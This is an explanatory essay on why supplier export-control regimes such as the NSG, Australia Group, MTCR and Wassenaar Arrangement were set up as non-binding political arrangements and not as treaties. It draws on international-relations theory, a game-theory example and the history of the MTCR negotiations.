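# Why Governments Made Export-Control Regimes Political Arrangements Rather Than Treaties

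## The supplier regimes and how they differ from treaties

An export-control regime is a group of governments that agree which weapons, materials and technologies their companies may sell abroad only with official permission. These groups are also called supplier regimes because most of their members are countries that make the goods in question. The four most important today are the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which covers nuclear exports; the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological ones; the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which covers missiles and drones; and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and the technology behind them. A smaller nuclear body, the Zangger Committee, works alongside the NSG. All of them came after CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies coordinated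 an embargo on the Soviet bloc from 1949.

None of the six is a treaty, although governments have signed treaties on the weapons themselves. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 all legally bind their parties. But when many of the same governments decided which valves, chemicals and machine tools a firm may ship, and to whom, they relied on understandings with no legal force.

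### Legal and political commitments

A treaty is a written agreement between states that they intend to be binding under international law. Each state must normally ratify the treaty as well as sign it. Ratification is a state's formal acceptance of the treaty and often needs the consent of its legislature. The treaty usually enters into force, or becomes binding, only after a set number of states have ratified it. A politically binding commitment requires none of these steps. Governments expect one another to keep it and may react badly when one doesn't, but breaking it does not violate international law.

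An agreement is a treaty if the governments making it intend to be legally bound, and that intention can be hard to tell from a document. Kal Raustiala's *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) mentions a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain in which the International Court of Justice held that an exchange of diplomatic notes amounted to a treaty. Raustiala regards such cases as highly unusual. Still, a government that wants no legal duty should say so in writing, and the regimes' members mostly have. The Australia Group's *Introduction* and the MTCR's website both explicitly deny any legal obligation. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement do so less directly, by leaving every measure to national law and policy.

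A political commitment is still a commitment, and outsiders often describe it in legal terms. For example, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, lists the entry requirements under the heading "Membership Obligations" in its profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

Members agree on guidelines and a control list. The guidelines are the criteria each government uses to decide whether to license an export. The control list names the goods, software and technology that need a licence. Many entries are dual-use items, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. Members decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a proposal. *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls*, part of an online course from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, says that consensus makes governments more likely to carry out what they agree to, but also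 makes agreement harder to reach.

The regimes also avoid the treaty term "state party" and call their members participating states, participating governments or partners. A country outside a regime can become an adherent by declaring that it will follow the regime's guidelines. Albania and Montenegro did so for the Australia Group in 2025, the first countries to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015 (Australia Group, 2026).

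### Six bodies, 1949 to 1996

The United States, Britain and France created CoCom, which grew to 17 members. It kept a nuclear list, a munitions list and an industrial list for dual-use goods that fitted neither of the others, according to *Multilateral export controls*, a paper from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank.

The Zangger Committee was formed to fill a gap in the NPT. Article III, paragraph 2 forbids parties to supply a country without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing it, unless safeguards apply to the material. Safeguards are the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The treaty does not define the equipment. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to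 work out a definition and common conditions of sale, so that they could fulfil this duty while competing fairly for orders. According to the committee's paper for the 2026 NPT review conference, the group decided that its status was informal and its decisions were not legally binding (Zangger Committee, 2026).

Seven suppliers then formed the NSG after India's 1974 nuclear test. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, the NSG issued guidelines in 1978 and a second set in 1992, after the discovery that Iraq had misused dual-use imports.

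The Australia Group was also a response to Iraq. Its *History* begins in early 1984, when a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had bought at least some of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Several countries responded with export controls, but these differed from one another, and buyers soon tried to get round them. Australia therefore proposed that the countries with controls meet to harmonise them, and fifteen met in Brussels in June 1985. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) describes how the group's remit grew to include biological weapons in 1991, and later to cover terrorists as well as states. The group now keeps five control lists.

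The Group of Seven industrial powers then created the MTCR in 1987. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996, with Russia among its founders. It had 33 founding states, according to György Molnár's *General Debate Statement* (2026), which he gave as head of the Arrangement's secretariat.

| Regime | Start and founders | Members in 2026 | What it controls | Wording on legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
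| CoCom | 1949: United States, Britain, France | Defunct; had 17 | Nuclear items, munitions, dual-use industrial goods | No public charter; the Elcano Royal Institute calls it "an informal regime" |
| Zangger Committee | 1971: 15 supplier states | 39 | Nuclear material and equipment covered by NPT Article III | Zangger Committee: decisions "would not be legally binding upon its members" |
| NSG | 1974–75: seven nuclear suppliers | 48 | Nuclear items; nuclear-related dual-use items | Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation: voluntary, hence "participating governments" |
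| Australia Group | 1985: 15 countries, with the European Commission | 42 countries and the EU | Chemical precursors, pathogens, toxins, related equipment and technology | Australia Group: participants "do not undertake any legally binding obligations" |
| MTCR | 1987: Group of Seven | 35 | Missiles, drones, their parts and technology | MTCR: "not a treaty and does not impose any legally binding obligations" |
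| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1995–96: 33 states | 42 | Conventional arms; related dual-use items | Wassenaar Arrangement: measures "implemented on the basis of national discretion" |

Two of the starting dates are ranges. Sources disagree about the NSG, which the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium dates to 1974 and the Elcano Royal Institute to 1975. The Wassenaar Arrangement was founded by a declaration in December 1995 and began work in 1996. A treaty's terms fix the date it becomes binding, whereas these groups simply started meeting.

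Membership in the four main regimes overlaps heavily. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and most EU countries belong to all four. Russia belongs to all but the Australia Group, and India to all but the NSG. Of the four, China belongs only to the NSG, though it is also a member of the Zangger Committee.

The regimes relate to treaty law in different ways. The Zangger Committee interprets a clause of the NPT. The Australia Group was meeting eight years before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, and its participants now say it helps implement that convention. The MTCR has no corresponding treaty on missile transfers.

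### From a list entry to a company's licence

The regimes' rules are not legally binding between governments, but the same rule can be ordinary law for a company, with penalties for breaking it.

Heavy water is water that contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, instead of ordinary hydrogen. Some reactors need it to run on natural uranium, and these reactors can produce plutonium for bombs. Laboratories and manufacturers also buy deuterium for non-reactor uses. Heavy water is on the Zangger Committee's control list, called the "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers IAEA safeguards.

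In November 2025 the committee's members agreed to amend the entry for deuterium and heavy water so that they would be controlled only when they were for use in a nuclear reactor. The IAEA published the amended list as a circular. No parliament had to approve the change, because the members had accepted no new duty under international law.

At this point nothing has changed for exporters, because each government still has to add the amendment to its own rules. The Zangger Committee's members set this pattern in the 1970s, when they accepted the original understandings by exchanging notes. The committee explains that the notes amounted to unilateral declarations that each state would give effect to the understandings through its own export-control legislation. The Qatar case shows why it was worth being clear about the status of such notes. Most members also wrote identical letters to the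 head of the IAEA, who circulated them in September 1974. Today the European Union usually adopts changes through its 2021 dual-use regulation, which has an annex combining the regimes' lists and applies directly in every member country.

Suppose a chemicals firm receives an order for heavy water. If the customer wants it for a reactor, the firm must apply for a licence from its own government, which makes the decision; the committee has no say. If the buyer is in a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the NPT, the understandings require that the heavy water not be diverted to weapons, that IAEA safeguards apply, and that it not be re-exported to another such state unless safeguards apply there too. If the customer is a drug laboratory, the list no longer covers the order, but the firm may still need a licence because governments in all four main regimes have adopted "catch-all" controls on unlisted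 goods. Under these controls, officials who suspect a forbidden end use can require a licence, and a firm that learns of such a use must report it.

A firm that ships without a required licence breaks national law and may be taken to court. Brockmann describes a standing Australia Group meeting where customs officers, prosecutors and intelligence officials compare such cases.

If a regime member grants a licence its partners think reckless, they can complain and trust it less afterwards, but they have no legal claim against it because the regime is a political understanding, not a treaty. Members have taken some care to protect this freedom. The MTCR's *Export Controls* page states that the regime takes no licensing decisions as a group and that each partner applies the guidelines by "sovereign national discretion". The Australia Group used nearly the same phrase in June 2026.

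Two binding rules also apply to exports. A party to the NPT that exported reactor fuel without safeguards would breach the treaty, even though the Zangger committee's list, which interprets the relevant clause in detail, has no legal force. Since 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 has also obliged every UN member to maintain controls that prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them, but it does not impose any particular regime's list. A state can therefore be legally required to control exports without being required to follow a regime's recommendations, although following them is a convenient way to comply.

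### Legal form is one feature among several

Whether an agreement is a treaty or a political understanding does not determine how strict, detailed or well policed it is. Raustiala's article separates an agreement's legal form from its substance, meaning how much change it demands of the states that join, and from its structure, meaning its provisions for monitoring them and dealing with breaches. Substance and structure vary by degree, but he argues that an agreement either binds in law or doesn't, and that the popular category of "soft law" blurs this difference.

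The features combine in many ways. The Basel Accord of 1988, in which central banks and regulators set capital standards for banks, has no legal force, by design. The US Senate and the Russian parliament both approved the Moscow Treaty of 2002 on nuclear arsenals, which by the White House's account codified reductions that Presidents Bush and Putin had already announced.

Weapons agreements vary just as much. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation in The Hague to monitor compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention is also a treaty, but its parties were still discussing a compliance and verification mechanism in 2026, half a century after it entered into force. None of the supplier regimes has inspectors, but their members tell one another about licences they have refused, and Wassenaar members also report some of the licences they have granted.

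The precision of a commitment doesn't depend on whether it is legally binding, either. MTCR partners have promised to refuse, in all but the most exceptional circumstances, to export a missile or drone able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Few treaties are more precise. Wassenaar members, by contrast, aim to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms, a phrase each government can interpret much as it likes. Raustiala doesn't treat precision as a separate test in his scheme, partly because an exact rule is not always better than a broad standard.

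Neither secrecy nor size distinguishes the regimes from treaties. CoCom worked in secret, but the Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement post their lists online. Treaties can be secret too, like the one under which Italy entered the First World War. The MTCR began with seven governments and the Wassenaar Arrangement with 33, while a treaty may have two parties or nearly every state in the world.

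The right way to test whether a regime works well because of its political form is to compare it with a treaty among the same states, with the same list and the same degree of confidentiality. The comparison may show that membership explains the success instead. Brockmann finds that the Australia Group has been the most consistent of the four main regimes at agreeing changes to its lists. All four have the same legal form, so form cannot explain the difference. The Elcano Royal Institute attributes the group's efficiency to its more homogeneous membership, which has never included Russia or China. That seems the better explanation, though Brockmann adds that even this like-minded group has gone ten years without a major reform.

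### Five claimed advantages and four explanations

Defenders of the political form usually claim some mix of five advantages for it:

- Governments need no ratification, so no legislature can delay the arrangement or vote it down.
- Officials can revise the control lists quickly as technology changes.
- Members can keep their discussions secret, and sometimes the arrangement itself.
- Membership is flexible: a group can start small, admit newcomers when it suits, and work with adherents who never join.
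- A government gains deniability, because it can take part without admitting in public that it has made a commitment.

These advantages may have been real without being the reason governments chose informal regimes. The most common explanation is that export controls had to be flexible, because goods and suppliers change too fast for a text that every state must ratify. A second is that no stronger arrangement was available, because some governments were willing to cooperate but not openly or under a legal duty. Critics of the regimes suspect that suppliers wanted to keep control of the rules and the admission of members, whereas a treaty conference would have given buyers a vote. The last view is that a treaty was possible all along and would have been worth the time and compromise it required, as campaigners for the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty believed about conventional weapons.

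At least in principle, we can use the negotiating record to distinguish these explanations. If governments wanted flexibility, negotiators should have turned down a treaty even when they could have had one. If nothing stronger was available, there should be evidence that someone proposed a stronger arrangement and was refused.

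## Theories of informal organizations applied to supplier regimes

Political scientists have developed the flexibility explanation into a general theory that governments choose an informal arrangement when it solves their particular cooperation problem better than a treaty would. Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power, and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, calls such accounts functionalist and contrasts them with explanations based on domestic constraints and power. Few functionalist accounts discuss export controls in detail, but together they imply fairly definite predictions about who should join a supplier regime, what its members should write down and when they should change their control lists.

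Most of this work builds on Lipson's *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991). Lipson argues that governments avoid treaties to escape a formal, visible pledge and the political obstacles of ratification, to agree quickly and quietly, and to stay free to modify or renounce the deal. He notes that the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took eight years to complete. SALT II, the 1979 US–Soviet treaty on nuclear arsenals, took seven, and the Senate never ratified it. As an example of a quiet deal, he cites the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States privately told Moscow that it expected to remove its missiles from Turkey. A modern treaty could hardly have contained that promise, because governments ratify treaties in public and register them with the United Nations.

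The same features make an informal promise less credible. A government that signs a treaty publicly stakes its reputation on keeping it. If it breaks its word, other states will concede less in return for its next promise. Fewer people see an informal promise, and its meaning is often unclear, so breaking it does less damage to a government's reputation, and partners who know this should rely on it less. For example, President Reagan, who disliked the SALT II treaty, said in 1982 that the United States "would not undercut" it if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He did not make clear which parts he meant, and in December 1986 the United States exceeded the treaty's limits.

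### What makes an organisation informal

Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, extended Lipson's idea from agreements to organisations. They define an informal intergovernmental organisation as a group of states that share an expectation about the group's purpose and meet regularly, but have no binding agreement, independent secretariat or headquarters. A formal organisation such as NATO has a treaty and a permanent staff. Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, tightened the definition to require at least three states, explicitly stated expectations, and representatives senior enough to make political commitments. They give the MTCR as an example of such an organisation.

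Vabulas and Snidal place international arrangements on a spectrum from least to most formal. It starts with no organisation, followed by unspoken norms, one-off understandings such as a summit communiqué, conference series, and informal organisations such as the G8. Treaties that set up a limited body, such as the war crimes tribunal for Rwanda, come next, followed by full organisations such as the World Trade Organization, and finally the European Union, which makes and enforces its own rules. Vabulas and Snidal warn that this order is rough, because an arrangement can be formal in one respect and informal in another.

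The 2011 paper's list of 29 informal organisations includes the NSG and the Australia Group, though it wrongly describes the Australia Group as a nuclear body. But Vabulas and Snidal expect such groups to run mostly on unwritten rules, whereas the supplier regimes have long technical lists and the Wassenaar Arrangement also has a secretariat. The book chapter *Soft Pooling* (2024) describes how states can decide collectively through an informal organisation without creating legal obligations or giving authority to an international body. This fits the supplier regimes fairly well, because their members agree control lists by consensus and leave every licence to national officials.

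Vabulas and Snidal assume that governments prefer the weakest institution that will do the job, and they set out what governments gain and lose by choosing an informal one:

- **Flexibility against commitment.** Members don't have to foresee every contingency and can adjust as they learn. Their partners have less to hold them to.
- **Speed.** Officials can agree and act without ratification or a bureaucracy, which helps most in a crisis. Following Lipson, Vabulas and Snidal add that a government which skips ratification also loses a chance to build support at home.
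- **Control of information.** Members can keep their discussions private because no reporting rules apply. The price is less public debate, and so less accountability.
- **Enforcement.** An informal group has no independent body to monitor members or judge a breach. Informality therefore suits problems where governments have little reason to cheat, where cheating does little harm to others, or where governments will not accept outside scrutiny.
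- **Secretariat costs.** A permanent staff can develop aims of its own, and members avoid that risk by doing without one. In the Australia Group, for example, Australia and France host the annual meetings. Members then have nobody neutral to check facts or coordinate a large group.

Enforcement is the awkward item for supplier regimes, because a government that restrains its exporters gives its competitors a reason to sell.

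### Two suppliers and one buyer

An example with invented numbers shows the problem. A country that may be building weapons wants to buy machine tools that only firms in countries A and B make. The order would bring a profit of 6 to a single seller, or 3 each if two sellers share it. If the buyer gets the tools from either country, A and B each suffer a security loss of 5. The table lists A's result first.

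| | B refuses the licence | B allows the sale |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses the licence** | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| **A allows the sale** | 1, −5 | −2, −2 |

Whatever B does, A does better by selling. It gets 1 instead of 0 if B refuses, and −2 instead of −5 if B sells. B faces the same choice, so both sell and get −2, although each would get 0 if both refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

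Suppose that both countries are selling and A tightens its controls alone. A's payoff falls from −2 to −5, B's rises to 1, and the buyer still gets the tools, so weapons technology spreads about as much as it would if no supplier had controls. The dilemma is dual because A has also left the market it wanted to influence. Its firms lose customers, and its government loses leverage over how other suppliers sell.

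A therefore needs B's cooperation, but it may not need a treaty to get it. If similar orders keep arriving, and each government will go back to selling once the other cheats, then cheating gains a government 1 today and loses it 2 in every later round. Let *d* be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one. The future loss is then 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least as large as the gain whenever *d* is a third or more. The threat of renewed competition is therefore enough to restrain moderately patient governments, provided that each can see what the other is selling. That is one reason for members to tell one another about the licences they refuse.

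A treaty would increase the penalty for cheating. If breaking it reduced a government's payoff by a further 2 through lost reputation, A would get −1 instead of 1 by selling while B refused. A would then keep its word as long as it trusted B to do the same. It isn't obvious why the two governments would reject such a treaty.

Guzman (2003) argues in *The Design of International Agreements* that governments that expect some breaches whatever they sign may knowingly choose the less credible promise, because penalties between states are mostly a net loss to the parties. When a firm breaks a contract, the damages it pays go to the other side, but when a state breaks a treaty, it loses reputation and its partner gains almost nothing from that loss. In Guzman's example, a dispute-settlement clause that raises compliance from 50 to 60 per cent leaves both states worse off, while one that raises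 it to 70 per cent leaves them better off.

The same arithmetic applies to the two suppliers. Some orders will be so large, or come at such a bad moment for a domestic industry, that a government will approve them whatever it has agreed. Suppose a political understanding holds 60 per cent of the time, and both countries sell when it fails. Each can expect 0.4 × −2, or −0.8. Under a treaty, each loses 4 in a breakdown, because both also lose reputation. If the treaty holds 70 per cent of the time, each can expect 0.3 × −4, or −1.2, which is worse. At 80 per cent the two forms are equal, and at 90 per cent the treaty is better, at −0.4. A treaty that doubles the loss from a breakdown is therefore better only if it more than halves the number of breakdowns.

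This argument counts only the suppliers' own gains and losses. The buyer's neighbours would presumably be happy for A and B to risk their reputations in return for slightly fewer breakdowns. The argument also assumes that breaking a treaty damages a government's reputation much more than breaking a political commitment does. Vabulas and Snidal point out that breaking non-binding promises harms governments too. If the harm is similar in both cases, legal form makes little difference to compliance or to the damage done by failure.

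Guzman gives little weight to flexibility as an explanation for informal agreements. He quotes Lipson's line that informal bargains are "willows not oaks", and replies that each government wants flexibility for itself but not for its partners. Negotiators can also write escape clauses, short notice periods and simple amendment procedures into a treaty. Where informal agreements are easier to change, he thinks the cause is domestic law and politics. If he is right, fast list revision is mostly a result of avoiding ratification rather than a separate advantage of the political form.

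### Telling sincere members from the rest

So far A and B have known each other's payoffs. In *The dilemma of informal governance with outside option as solution*, Verdier (2015) considers governments that don't know each other's payoffs. Some, which Verdier calls "harmony" types, want to cooperate whatever the others do. Others have the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and would rather cheat.

Negotiating and ratifying a treaty takes time and political effort, which a government that means to cheat has less reason to spend. That effort helps separate sincere governments from insincere ones, but an informal group doesn't require it. In Verdier's model, every government accepts the invitation to join an informal group, after which the harmony types cooperate and the others exploit them. Governments that avoid the effort of a treaty therefore also lose a way to learn whom to trust. Because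 a government can't directly observe whether others are like-minded, it doesn't help much to reply, as many scholars do, that informal groups consist of like-minded states. If all the members did want the same thing, they would also have little need for an agreement.

Verdier argues that the freedom to leave can discourage cheating in informal groups. He compares treaties to marriage, with its expensive wedding and the prospect of a costly divorce, and informal groups to couples who stay together because either partner could find someone else. A government with other potential partners can drop one that cheats. Governments that are only mildly tempted to cheat will therefore comply, because they would rather keep a partner they know to be reliable than risk one they don't know.

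In Verdier's model, A can punish B by giving up on it and cooperating with a third country instead. This threat works less well for export controls than for most kinds of cooperation, because B can still sell the machine tools. A supplier is worth having in the group because of what it could sell outside it, so the other members can't replace it with another country. They can threaten to withhold intelligence, technology or easy access to their own exports, but these sanctions differ from the one Verdier models.

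The regimes also screen candidates without a treaty. A government must already have effective export controls to join the Wassenaar Arrangement, so it has to pass laws, hire licensing officers and turn away some business before it gets any of the benefits of membership. The existing members must then agree unanimously to admit it. Verdier's claim that informal groups can't make sincerity costly to fake seems too strong here, although a government can pass a law and not enforce it.

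Verdier's historical prediction fits the record less well. He expects formal agreements when the great powers are divided into rigid blocs, because states then have no other partners to turn to, and informal ones when the blocs dissolve. He describes CoCom as the only informal export-control regime of the Cold War, with three others following "in the final years and after". But CoCom began in 1949, when the blocs were hardening. The Zangger Committee began in 1971, and the United States and the Soviet Union were both founders of the NSG, which Verdier dates to 1974. Five of the six regimes predate the fall of the Berlin Wall.

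### Who joins

The two-supplier example suggests a simpler account of membership. A government that wants restraint has to recruit the other sellers. The result is a kind of cartel, but one that withholds goods to keep them from certain buyers rather than to raise prices. The United States, which has usually had the strictest controls, has the most to gain from getting others to adopt its standard. Bargaining is easier among a few governments, so one would expect the founders to be the smallest group of suppliers that can make a difference, and to bring in secondary and emerging suppliers later.

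The members of a regime can't leave other suppliers out for long. Suppose a third country, C, starts making machine tools and will sell them to anyone. If A and B both refuse to sell, C takes the whole order and they lose 5 each. If they sell too, each gets a third of the profit, which reduces its loss to 3. A and B will probably stop holding back unless they persuade C to join them.

The record largely fits a pattern of informal organizations starting small and then growing. The NSG, the MTCR and the Australia Group have all more than doubled in size since their founding. *Organization without delegation* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2013) says in a note that the early NSG's narrow membership was part of why governments needed a separate, wider study of the nuclear fuel cycle. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an exception because it started large, though it could build on CoCom's membership.

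The idea that informal groups should be small fits the regimes' beginnings better than their present state. In the 2020 dataset of 149 informal organisations, Vabulas and Snidal found an average of 24 members, compared with 37 for formal ones. They suggest that informal groups suit states with shared preferences and coordinate large numbers poorly because they have no staff. Four of the five surviving supplier regimes now have more members than the average formal organisation. Informal organisations may not be smaller in general, either, since *The new terrain of global governance*, which presents a different dataset, reports that the two kinds are similar in size.

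The cartel account and Verdier's also conflict over whom a regime should admit. A cartel needs every important seller, including the untrustworthy ones, while an informal group with weak enforcement should admit only like-minded states. The Australia Group, which has neither Russia nor China, looks like Verdier's kind of group, while the NSG, which has both, looks like a cartel. The MTCR admitted Russia but not China, so it partly fits each theory. The cartel account also doesn't obviously explain why Iceland and Luxembourg belong to the MTCR. One could answer that goods pass through small countries, or that membership rewards allies, but these explanations would make the theory fit almost any membership list.

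### What members write down and when they change it

The Wassenaar Arrangement's general aims are vague, but its control lists are extremely precise. That precision would be surprising if informality were mainly a way of keeping promises vague. The prisoner's dilemma explains it better, because when each government's restraint depends on the other's, both need to know exactly what counts as cheating. Verdier argues that imprecise treaty rules lead governments to punish each other over honest disagreements, and this seems to apply equally well to suppliers with no treaty.

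The theory explains secrecy better. Vabulas and Snidal suggest that governments may want to publish their standards for nuclear exports while keeping the information they need to apply them away from dangerous buyers. Most of the regimes do roughly this, publishing their lists so that exporters can follow them and exchanging intelligence and licence refusals in private. But a treaty could also provide for a public list and confidential consultations, so the pattern shows that secrecy was useful without showing that it required a political arrangement.

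The flexibility theory predicts that governments, having chosen informality to keep up with technology, will revise their lists steadily. The cartel account predicts that, because restraint loses them sales, they will put off tightening it until a shock exposes a gap they can't ignore, act together in a hurry, and then neglect the regime until the next shock. The big changes mostly fit the second pattern. The founding of the NSG, its second set of guidelines and the founding of the Australia Group each came after a shock in India or Iraq.

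Smaller changes do not seem to require a crisis. None preceded the Zangger Committee's decision in 2025 to stop controlling heavy water for non-reactor uses, though that decision relaxed a control and so no supplier lost sales. The Australia Group has kept amending its lists during a decade without major reform. Technical upkeep seems fairly continuous, while governments seem to need a shock before they accept new kinds of restraint. This is hard to test because governments discover illicit purchases all the time, and researchers may label one a shock only if a reform followed. A proper test would define shocks in advance and count those that led to no reform.

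### Where the theory fits any outcome

The same difficulty is more serious for enforcement. Vabulas and Snidal expect governments to choose a formal organisation when they need strong protection against cheating. Suppliers have an obvious incentive to cheat, and one careless sale can harm everybody, so by this reasoning export controls should be in a treaty, yet all six regimes are informal. The theory can account for this because it also allows for governments that refuse outside scrutiny of sensitive matters. But if the only evidence that governments dislike scrutiny is that they didn't sign a treaty, no case could count against the theory.

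In the Vabulas and Snidal dataset, 32 per cent of informal organisations deal mainly with security, compared with 4 per cent of formal ones. Governments might prefer informality in security because they value their autonomy or need secrecy, or they might have wanted treaties and failed to agree on them. Any of these explanations would produce the same percentages, so the percentages don't show why these organisations are informal. The subject alone can't determine how sensitive governments are to scrutiny, because most Australia Group members also accepted international inspection of their chemical industries under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

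Flexibility has a similar problem as an explanation of how long regimes last, because it is used to explain both why members can leave easily and why they stay. Lipson's argument implies that informal arrangements are easy to abandon. Yet Vabulas and Snidal found that only 13 per cent of the informal organisations in their data had ended without a replacement, against 34 per cent of formal ones in a separate study, and they attribute the difference to flexibility. The problem would remain even if the figures were perfect, but the comparison favours informal groups, which are younger on average and may leave no trace when they fail early.

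Guzman's version is more exact but no easier to check, because it depends on how often each form of promise would fail, and we can observe only the form that governments chose. To test any of these theories on a particular regime, we need evidence, independent of the choice itself, of what its founders feared and wanted, such as the alternatives they considered and their reasons for rejecting them.

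## Why the missile regime's negotiators rejected a treaty

Richard Speier, an American negotiator, later explained why the MTCR isn't a treaty. He joined the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1982 and spent ten years helping to design, negotiate and run the regime, whose origins he described in *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995). In a chapter from about the same time, *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?*, he writes that the negotiators considered the features of a treaty and rejected them, and argues that this was the right decision. No other participant has made the case for flexibility so fully, but a State Department colleague remembers the talks differently.

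### Seven governments, 1982 to 1987

American officials began to worry seriously about the spread of missiles in the late 1970s. The Soviet Union was selling short-range Scuds to Arab countries. But according to Bowen's *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (1997), American officials worried more about Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India, which were building their own rockets with parts and know-how from a few industrial countries. Buyers could get much of this through ordinary commercial licences by saying it was for civilian use.

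On 30 November 1982, President Reagan signed a classified directive, *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy* (1982). It directed officials to "seek cooperation with supplier nations" by finding out what was on sale abroad and consulting on what to restrict. It did not mention a treaty. It also allowed the president to exempt friends and allies case by case. Such exemptions would have been awkward under a treaty with the same rules for everyone.

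The talks began in 1983 and ended with an agreement among the Group of Seven: the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Japan and West Germany. TIME reported in 1987 that the negotiators had worked in "extraordinary secrecy" for four years.

The State Department colleague, a diplomat who worked on the early consultations, writes in *MTCR* (2018), a personal blog post, that Richard Perle, the Pentagon's lead official on CoCom, wanted a very restrictive treaty modelled on the NPT. By this account, the other G7 governments strongly opposed the idea when the State Department consulted them. Developing countries already resented the NPT for letting the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, and the allies didn't want to offend them again. The allies were more receptive to a suppliers' group like the NSG or the Zangger Committee, but still resisted strict controls, because Perle was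 already pressing them hard in CoCom and they didn't want to give Washington another forum for doing so.

On 16 April 1987 the White House announced "a new policy" that it was adopting "in common with" the other six governments (White House, 1987). It added that a common list would prevent any of the seven from gaining a commercial advantage, the problem the two machine-tool suppliers faced.

The published text, the U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987), reads as one government's decision about its own exports. The United States "decided" to follow the guidelines from that day, in accordance with national legislation, and left each decision to transfer the most sensitive items to its own "sole and sovereign judgment". It promised the other governments only that it would exchange information "as necessary and appropriate".

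Under the guidelines, suppliers required binding promises from buyers but not from one another. Before exporting one of the most sensitive items, the United States would require "binding government-to-government undertakings" from the recipient about how it would use the item and whether it could transfer the item to others.

The arrangement also accommodated governments that wanted less publicity. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) notes that France, Italy and West Germany did not publicly announce their participation in 1987, although the White House had named them. *Pages 94-96 from FCO 46-8067* (NonPro Archive, 2023), a summary of a confidential British embassy letter, describes American efforts to get Moscow to associate itself with the MTCR by name. The Russians preferred a looser reference to "export guidelines", which would hardly have been possible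 if joining meant signing a treaty.

### The 300-kilometre line and the space-launch dispute

The guidelines divide goods into two categories. Category I includes complete rockets and drones able to carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with major parts such as rocket stages and guidance sets. The governments agreed never to export factories for making these items, and to export the items only on "rare occasions". Category II contains less sensitive items, such as propellants, structural materials and missile computers, and governments consider their export case by case.

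Bowen explains that 500 kilograms was roughly the minimum weight of a crude nuclear warhead, and that 300 kilometres matched the distances in the smallest regions where countries might use nuclear missiles, chiefly the Middle East. According to a Canadian government release that Ozga cites, 300 kilometres was also a convenient and achievable line for export controls.

Even this line takes judgment to apply. China, for example, developed the M-11 missile for export, and Bowen gives its range as 280 kilometres. A rocket generally flies farther with a lighter load, so a missile that can't reach 300 kilometres with a heavy warhead may exceed that range with a 500-kilogram one. Licensing officials therefore have to estimate what a missile could do rather than rely only on its advertised range.

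Rockets for launching satellites caused more trouble. They share interchangeable hardware, technology and factories with ballistic missiles, so a country that buys a launch rocket has most of what it needs for a missile. But the allies had civilian programmes to protect. Through the European Space Agency, firms in different countries made rocket parts, shipped them around Europe for assembly and sent the finished rocket to the launch site in French Guiana. The State Department diplomat recalls that European governments feared the regime would add bureaucracy at each step. Bowen adds that governments would have to extend their controls from munitions to dual-use goods, and might damage relations with developing countries.

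This dispute lasted about 18 months, roughly a third of the negotiation. The seven governments placed space-launch rockets in Category I, under the same threshold as missiles, and declared that the guidelines were not designed to impede space programmes "as long as such programs could not contribute to nuclear weapons delivery systems". Because the two kinds of rocket are interchangeable, that condition made the reassurance weaker than it seemed.

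It was mostly the United States' allies who yielded, although Speier writes that all seven governments "yielded to the laws of physics". Reagan's 1982 directive had already said that a country might develop missiles through an ostensibly civilian space programme. Bowen describes the 18 months as the time the United States needed to persuade the others, and Ozga reports that the regime's original restrictions were "virtually identical" to existing American ones.

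### Speier's arguments against a treaty

Speier concedes that a treaty is the most binding kind of international agreement, and that it can make rules durable and provide for enforcement and verification. But he thinks a treaty would have weakened missile controls, for several reasons. The only reasons he attributes to the original negotiators concern the need for case-by-case judgment.

**Components need individual decisions.** Some missiles are too dangerous to export, while others, such as anti-tank and air-defence missiles, can help a country resist a stronger attacker. Officials can usually tell complete missiles apart, but many components could go into either kind. Treaty rules must be clear enough to enforce as law, and Speier argues that subtle exceptions would usually require a body with authority to interpret them. The seven governments could have created an organisation like CoCom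 to review exports, but CoCom consumed "enormous bureaucratic resources", and much of the trade in missile components is harmless.

CoCom is a strange example for Speier to choose, because it was not a treaty either. Its burden came from reviewing exports collectively, and the seven governments could have avoided that in a treaty by each making their own licensing decisions. Treaties can also contain broad standards, such as the NPT's clause on nuclear equipment, which the Zangger Committee later spelled out. A missile treaty could similarly have obliged governments to apply a "strong presumption" against Category I exports. Like the guidelines, that obligation would have been hard to enforce.

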